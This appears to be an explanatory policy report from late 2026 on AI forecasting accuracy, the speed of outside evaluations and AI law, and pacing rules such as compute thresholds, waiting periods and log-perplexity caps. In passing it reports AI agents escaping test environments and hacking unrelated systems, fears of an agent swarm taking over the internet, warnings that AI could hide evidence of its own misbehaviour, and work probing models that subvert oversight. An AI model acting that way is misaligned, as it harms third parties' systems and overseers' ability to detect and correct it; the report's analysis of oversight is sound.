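| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
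| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but on Cybench several respondents didn't extend the existing trend, or assumed companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the starting figure was out of date, but also because many assumed growth of two- to threefold a year, when actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

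People who expected human-level AI sooner predicted the next year's test scores about as well as people who expected it later, so we can't use the accuracy of those predictions to judge whose date to trust.

Longer forecasts did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

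| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so a general distrust of new technology can't be the reason. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. This is only modest evidence for extrapolation, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities outside AI, where such a program does well.

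Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters also underestimated progress over the following years. In August 2025, Todd predicted scores of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most people expected. The best model reached 94% in September 2026. Todd attributes the underestimate to two mistakes. The first was assuming a pace halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend after it, when the faster trend continued. The second was projecting low benchmark scores forward by adding percentage points rather than multiplying.

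The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, having expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

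### Size and direction of the errors

Most of the errors that we can express as speeds are within a factor of two. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would be 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as it was. Effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, grew 1.85 times as fast as Cotra expected. An error of this size moves a date one year away by six to twelve months and a date 30 years away by a decade or more.

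Most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off than experts. *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies were exceptions. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasts that are too slow are also easier to identify early. When AI does something in 2026 that researchers expected in 2054, the error is immediately clear, but a forecast for 2027 can't be shown to be too fast until that year ends. Many of the misses also come from the same two years of unusually fast progress, so they are not fully independent tests of forecasting accuracy.

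Forecasters have predicted physical inputs better than capabilities. Cotra's figures for spending and chip prices held up for five years, and most of the compute predictions in *AI 2027* were on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Forecasters predicted test scores about as well as physical inputs one year ahead, but not three or more years ahead. Revenue was even harder to predict. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while *AI 2027* had predicted $38 billion for its leading company. Forecasters have been least reliable at inferring what a model can do from its compute, a step that depends on algorithms, data and post-training.

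## How long testing, review and lawmaking take

Because forecasts of capability are unreliable, overseers mostly have to find out what a model can do after it has been trained. At the central rate, effective compute grows 1.25-fold during a one-month delay, about twofold in three months and 15-fold in a year. Training compute alone grows 1.14-fold, 1.5-fold and 5-fold over the same periods. If a tenfold gain in effective compute makes a model's time horizon four times as long, a doubling makes it about 1.5 times as long.

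If Anthropic's progress really has doubled in speed, the growth factors for effective compute must be squared for that company, which would mean a fourfold gain in three months.

### Testing a model before release

Outside testers have removed most of the delay between a model's release and their published results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations by date. In 2024, its reports on GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 12 and 19 weeks after the models did. For GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, the companies gave METR early access, and its reports came out on release day. For DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which METR tested without the developer's involvement, the delay was six to seven weeks.

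But early access leaves little time for testing. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In its summary, METR (2026) calls the result a preliminary assessment and says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. Effective compute grows only 1.1-fold in two weeks, so the delay is negligible. But a test this short can't reveal much that the developer doesn't already know, especially now that, as Kinniment and colleagues report, capabilities are getting harder to measure.

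### Reviewing a company's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks from all its models together, and METR reviews parts of them. These reviews go deeper and take longer. METR took 29 days to review a report dated 11 February 2026 on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's broader February report came out on 8 May, 10 to 14 weeks after the report.

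The next report came out on 14 August and ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published one review of it on 20 October and another on 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report. The second review covered models that existed on 15 July, so its information was almost four months old when it was published. In that time, effective compute grows about 2.3-fold and training compute 1.65-fold. The public learned in November that METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July.

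Reporting at intervals adds to the delay. The August report covered February to July, so a problem that arose in early February could have waited six months for the report and nearly three more for the review. Over nine months, effective compute grows 7.6-fold and training compute 3.3-fold. Some problems also go unnoticed for a long time. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Effective compute grows 12-fold in eleven months, and a faster outside review of the published reports would not have shortened the gap.

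### Where the weeks go

Testing can take less time than reviewing and publishing the results. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The assessment window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. METR published the report nine weeks later, on 19 May. In between, it wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval to release non-public information, and sent them a draft a week before publication.

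METR's reviews of the August report support the same conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based on the report alone. It still appeared only 16 days before the review that drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the lighter review but asked for no redactions. Staff time and the company's check of the text probably took up more of the 67 days than the analysis did.

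More staff and standard agreements could shorten these steps. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months of 2026, and separate teams can review separate sections at the same time. Secure access is harder to speed up because companies have good reason to vet outsiders carefully. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

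Evidence from actual use can't be sped up. In its review of the sabotage report, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The May review relied on this kind of evidence even more. METR said that with only the February report, it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A reviewer who has to decide before release doesn't have evidence from public use, and a model that a company uses only internally never produces any.

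Faster releases make it harder for assessments to keep up. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. At that pace, six more models would come out during an eleven-week assessment. Many releases are smaller or cheaper variants, and effective compute grows only about 1.4-fold in seven weeks, so the six models wouldn't each be a new generation. But each would be in use for only about twelve days, on average, before the next one arrived.

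In its four-company assessment, METR examined the companies rather than individual releases, and tested their strongest internal models. This avoids starting again with every product. The main delay then becomes the interval between assessments, and METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026, around nine months after the first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work on a company's premises with access to some of its internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, because Anthropic couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them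 to redact certain sensitive findings.

Under this arrangement, METR assessed Anthropic's research speed from 12 August to 29 October, as Bot Mutiny reports, and published on 5 November. Clearing and publishing the report took one week, compared with nine for the four-company assessment, though the comparison is not quite fair because four companies take longer to satisfy than one. In return, METR had to accept redactions, so outsiders got the conclusion quickly but can't check it.

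OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI has to approve the staff, can request redactions and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results for models that only OpenAI uses.

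Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. If so, a second round might have to follow the four months of work. Transluce already expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

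| Outside assessment | Time | Effective compute (15× a year) | Training compute (5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos 5.1 before release | 2 weeks | 1.1× | 1.06× |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 4 weeks | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| Four companies, first test to publication | 13 weeks | 2.0× | 1.5× |
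| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | 2.5× | 1.7× |

None of these gains is large compared with the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If assessors' findings led directly to decisions, outside review could keep up reasonably well. But assessors can't stop a release or a training run, so the table leaves out the last part of the response time, when someone with authority acts.

Embedding may shorten that part if the findings go to the right people. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said can delay a release. The public may have to wait longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for weaknesses that others could exploit, such as the several METR found during three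 weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system. But if assessors find that a model shouldn't be in use at all, the same waiting period delays any response from outside the company.

### The EU AI Act

Laws take years to pass and enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, on 21 April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models, began on 2 August 2026.

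| Stage | Dates | Months | Effective compute (15× a year) | Training compute (5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force | April 2021 – August 2024 | 39 | 7,200× | 200× |
| Entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 – August 2025 | 12 | 15× | 5× |
| Duties to enforcement powers | August 2025 – August 2026 | 12 | 15× | 5× |
| Whole period | April 2021 – August 2026 | 63 | 1.6 million× | 4,900× |

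The figure of 1.6 million is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithms kept improving threefold every year. The figure for training compute is easier to check. GPT-6 Astra, released a month after the enforcement powers began, used about 3,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3, the best-known large model when the Commission made its proposal.

The original proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before the member states agreed on their negotiating position. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its version in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final rules that December. The slow process had one advantage, because an Act passed in 2022 would probably have needed amending almost immediately.

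Lawmakers allowed the final two years in the table so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire staff and oversee a code of practice. The code came out only in July 2025, weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even after the law had entered into force, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

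### The compute threshold

The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", including testing the models, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, the Commission said it would cover GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

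The threshold once covered only the two or three strongest models, but it now covers many ordinary ones. Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the threshold. To stay at the same distance from the frontier, the threshold would have had to rise fivefold a year, to about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

Better algorithms create the opposite problem because they keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute fell threefold a year, the threshold would have had to fall 27-fold over the same three years to keep covering models as capable as those it first covered. Lawmakers can't use a single threshold to cover small models that have become powerful while also exempting companies whose models no longer stand out, because the first requires lowering it and the second requires raising it. They therefore have to decide whether they care about the strongest models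 of the day or about a fixed level of danger.

The Commission can designate a model below the Act's threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and a company can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Effective compute would grow two- to fourfold during that period, compared with 7,200-fold while the EU was making the original law.

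### The Commission and the 2026 agent incidents

An early test of the new powers came in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about one of these incidents, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

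Counting only from the Senate testimony, about nine weeks had passed, enough for effective compute to grow 1.6-fold and training compute 1.3-fold. That is about as long as an outside review takes and far shorter than lawmaking takes. But opening an investigation isn't a binding decision. The Commission opened its first formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine in that case two years later. If a case against an AI developer took as long, effective compute would grow 225-fold and training compute 25-fold before the first fine.

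The AI Act may allow a faster response, because the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it is unclear whether these powers apply here, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission would have to wait until a model reached the market or ask legislators to change the law, which could take years.

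### California's law

California acted faster, though it needed two attempts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. His second bill, SB 53, began in January 2025, became law in September and took effect on 1 January 2026. The second bill took a year and the whole effort took 23 months, long enough for effective compute to grow about 180-fold and training compute 22-fold.

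SB 53 is narrower than the bill the governor vetoed. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety frameworks. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Effective compute grows only 1.1-fold in 15 days, but the law doesn't give the state a general power to hold back a model after reading such a report. A state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

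### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between new technology and the rules for it the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, made the term well known. In his chapter, Marchant distinguishes two causes. The first is that lawmakers write rules for the technology of their day, as though it would stay the same. The second is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at changing rules. The AI Act's compute threshold is an example of the first cause, and the 39 months spent negotiating the Act are closer to the second.

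*Recurring Dilemmas*, a 2007 article by Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes four problems that new technology can create for law. It may call for new rules, leave people unsure how old rules apply, make a rule cover too much or too little, or make a rule obsolete. These distinctions are more useful than a general complaint that law is slow, because the problems need different remedies. A court or regulator can settle how the research exemption applies to agent tests. But a threshold that covers too many weak models and too few strong ones needs a different test of capability, and passing the same rule faster wouldn't fix it.

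In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, that saw dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem.

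The Collingridge dilemma implies that responding fastest isn't always best. A regulator who acts on a model before anyone has used it acts before effective compute grows further, but lacks the kind of evidence that METR relied on for Opus 4.6. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem, and instead recommended decisions that are easy to recognize as wrong and easy to reverse, and technologies that leave other options open. Releasing a model to a few customers first fits this advice well, but publishing its weights doesn't, because nobody can recall the copies.

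### Why institutions may cope better than this suggests

All these comparisons measure the growth of effective compute, but harm may not grow as quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps with different speeds. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators already require evidence of safety.

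If they are right, the years lawmaking takes matter much less for AI in hospitals, courts or aircraft, because the law has to keep up with adoption rather than invention. The argument is weaker for harms that need few users. The agent incidents happened during testing, before any customers had adopted the systems, and a single criminal group can adopt a new hacking tool without reorganizing an industry. AI companies also adopt their own models within weeks. In these cases, delays in testing, internal review and enforcement still matter.

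Regulators can move quickly in an emergency, too. Authorities in China, Europe and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash, on 10 March 2019, but that was more than four months after the first. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the companies applied, but it had first asked for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose. Emergencies shorten decisions and paperwork, but not the time it takes to notice a danger or to see how something works in use.

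These agencies were also using powers they already had. Italy's data protection authority did the same in AI when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, ten days after the company released R1. It relied on EU privacy rules that had applied since 2018. Effective compute grows less than 1.1-fold in ten days. Standing powers remove the longest delay, the wait for a new law, but only for problems that the old law covers. Privacy law, for example, gave the authority no basis for judging whether R1 could help someone attack a computer network.

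AI can also speed up the overseers' work. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. If analysis takes up 60% of an eleven-week assessment and AI makes it ten times as fast, the assessment would take five weeks, and effective compute would grow 1.3-fold in that time instead of 1.8-fold. Even if analysis were instant, interviews, access and the company's approval would still take more than four weeks. Overseers also have to check the AI's work, and in October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. A reviewer who uses one model to search another's records for such evidence needs some other way to tell whether the search missed anything.

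## Rules tied to the rate of progress

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date within a few years, so Anthropic and OpenAI have added a trigger to their safety policies that applies when AI progress becomes much faster than it used to be. A rule like this doesn't need a new number every year. It also directly targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. But someone has to measure the speed over many months and choose a baseline to compare it with.

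### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments on catastrophic risks, defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate within a single year. It measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold growth in training compute, 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency and threefold in post-training. Two years at that rate give a 1,225-fold increase (35²), which the company rounded to about 1,000.

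Whether effective compute grows 1,000-fold in a year depends on which software improvements one counts. The central estimate of 15-fold growth a year leaves out most of post-training. At that rate, progress would have to become 2.6 times as fast to reach the threshold, since doubling the pace would give only 225-fold growth. If all software improvements bring a tenfold gain each year, effective compute grows 50-fold, and progress would need to be only 1.8 times as fast.

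Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. The two readings differ greatly, because Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

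Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.

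In a footnote's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost, would also meet the threshold.

The new definition doesn't depend on an old estimate of growth, but it lets the company choose the baseline. "Sustained" means lasting at least three model generations, and a generation has no fixed size. METR found speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed Anthropic's index in different ways, so the choice of method can decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

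OpenAI's threshold is much higher. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement becomes "critical" when a model matches a superhuman research scientist, or when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this continues for several months. The framework's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at the threshold pace. If a generation meant a step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29 months, the threshold would be nearly six months.

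| Threshold | Speed-up required | Growth in effective compute over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2× the 2018–2024 average | about 1,000× |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2× | 225× |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5× | about 760,000× |

The last two rows assume a baseline of 15-fold growth a year. OpenAI's threshold would then correspond to a tenfold gain every two months. Reaching it also has heavier consequences, because the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company could double its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic probably has, and still be far below this threshold.

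### Anthropic's threshold in practice

In August 2026 Anthropic said it hadn't reached its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition of the threshold among the policy changes since its previous report, and SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Brinsa, the private version went further and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two overall. METR, which read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

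METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Part of the problem is that the policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the pace has doubled, only that it must be plausible that AI caused the doubling. Because the central estimate is just below two, the answer depends on how sure the company has to be. If it must think a doubling more likely than not, its August conclusion was defensible. If a plausible doubling is enough, the private report had already acknowledged one. The word "expect" also counts against the August conclusion, because even if the pace was slightly below double in July, Anthropic had good reason to think that stronger models would raise it.

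Anthropic's position changed within days in November. It told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

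This came 118 days after the mid-July date of the models in dispute. If effective compute grew at the doubled rate of 225-fold a year, it rose nearly sixfold in that time. Anthropic had all the data and could decide without anyone's permission, so a regulator with less access would probably take longer.

But the declaration led to fewer changes than one might expect. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. The company had launched the security projects by April. None of these measures limits how fast it develops new models.

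Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2026 policy argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore recommends the most demanding measures for the whole industry, because Anthropic can't promise to follow them alone. Anthropic may still pause, but crossing the rate threshold doesn't by itself require it to.

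### From an open letter to a waiting period

Other proposals would limit the pace directly. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

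On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a particular limit, so a company could support the letter without slowing down. The letter also left open what to measure and who should measure it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

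Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. Current models are strong enough for this, and in his view even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining that time would require a considerable slowdown. If critical capabilities were two years away, one extra year would mean progressing at two thirds of the current pace, and two extra years at half.

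*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. The legislation would also set a "speed limit" on self-improvement by making a developer that trains a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

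Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. He said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic had also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then. Staff used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the central rate, effective compute grows 1.4-fold in six weeks.

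### How much a wait would slow progress

A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes capability research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did, work that takes 90 days with the old model would take about 69 days with the new one. A 90-day wait would therefore delay progress by about 21 days.

| Wait | Growth in effective compute at 15× a year | Time lost in this example | Most generations in one year |
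|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1× | 3 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.6× | 14 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 2× | 21 days | 4 |

The last column shows when a wait would matter most. If models could build their successors within days, each new generation would still have to wait before starting on the next. A 90-day wait would limit this process to about four generations a year, but a 14-day wait would hardly limit it, since it would allow 26.

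Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping, but he now thinks slowing only to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

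Amodei describes the 14 days as a first small step, and argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor. That is true, but overseers also need enough time to do something useful. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which fits into 90 days but not 60. METR had about two weeks with Claude Mythos 5.1, and could run only a few tests of its own.

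Safety research could make better use of a short wait, because Anthropic's rule only forbids using the new model to improve capabilities. Noahpinion cites a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The models and the researchers each had five to seven days, so two such projects would fit into a 14-day wait. Less clearly defined safety problems would probably take longer.

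The rule would also be fairly easy to evade. Someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, when training ends, and which research counts as improving capabilities, and under the voluntary version Anthropic decides. A developer could divide a large advance into several small ones, none of which triggers a wait. It could use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ends, or train an older model on the new one's outputs. Making models follow instructions more reliably helps both safety and capability, so a company could classify that work either way. If a new model went on sale during the wait, competitors could use it for their own research.

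Evaluators inside the company could detect some of this from its records. Amodei calls placing them there the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. But access doesn't always settle a dispute, since METR saw extensive data at Anthropic and still found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

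### A cap on log-perplexity

OpenAI would rather limit a property of the models themselves. Pachocki wants log-perplexity to inform shared safety standards and future pacing. He decided to publish OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) describes the aim as binding limits based on one measure for all large laboratories.

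Such a limit could forbid models with a log-perplexity below a given level, such as 0.70, or it could allow log-perplexity to fall by at most a fixed amount each year, such as the 0.022 that OpenAI averaged from 2022 to early 2026.

Capping log-perplexity has a clear advantage over capping training compute, because it would also cover gains from better pre-training algorithms. A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase isn't sure log-perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing, but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

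A neutral body would need to do the measuring. Competitors can't test their models on OpenAI's internal code unless OpenAI shares it, and if it did, one of them could train on it. The neutral body would therefore need secret, regularly updated text, as well as a way to correct for differences between tokenizers. Its measurements would also have to be very precise, because an error of 0.01 equals about three weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent rate and more than five months at the older one.

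A cap would also give companies a reason to want bad scores, whereas they now benefit from good ones. It is easier to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them. For example, a developer could submit an early version of its base model for measurement, then keep training it on general text and call this post-training.

Even a developer that followed the rules could keep making progress through reinforcement learning, which barely changes log-perplexity. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that a cap on the log-perplexity of base models would at most halve the speed of AI progress. If progress were halved, the top ECI score would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14. The ends of his interval give 5 to 10 points. The 7-point rate is close to the 6 points a year that models without reasoning have gained.

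Halving the speed would still be enough to cancel the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. But half is an upper bound, because Ivanov's estimate describes a period in which companies were free to improve pre-training, and under a cap they would move researchers and chips into post-training. A cap on log-perplexity would work better alongside a limit on the finished model's capabilities, although that limit would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability with benchmarks.

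### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic and its largest competitors can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new company can, and an agreement among them to slow down would look much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination raise legal problems and need government support.

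Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own benefit would more likely ask for the opposite. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a wait that applies only to frontier models would mostly affect the leading developers.

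Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace. Anthropic's choices support his objection, since it adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends for everyone. It also sets the length of its wait and decides when to end it.

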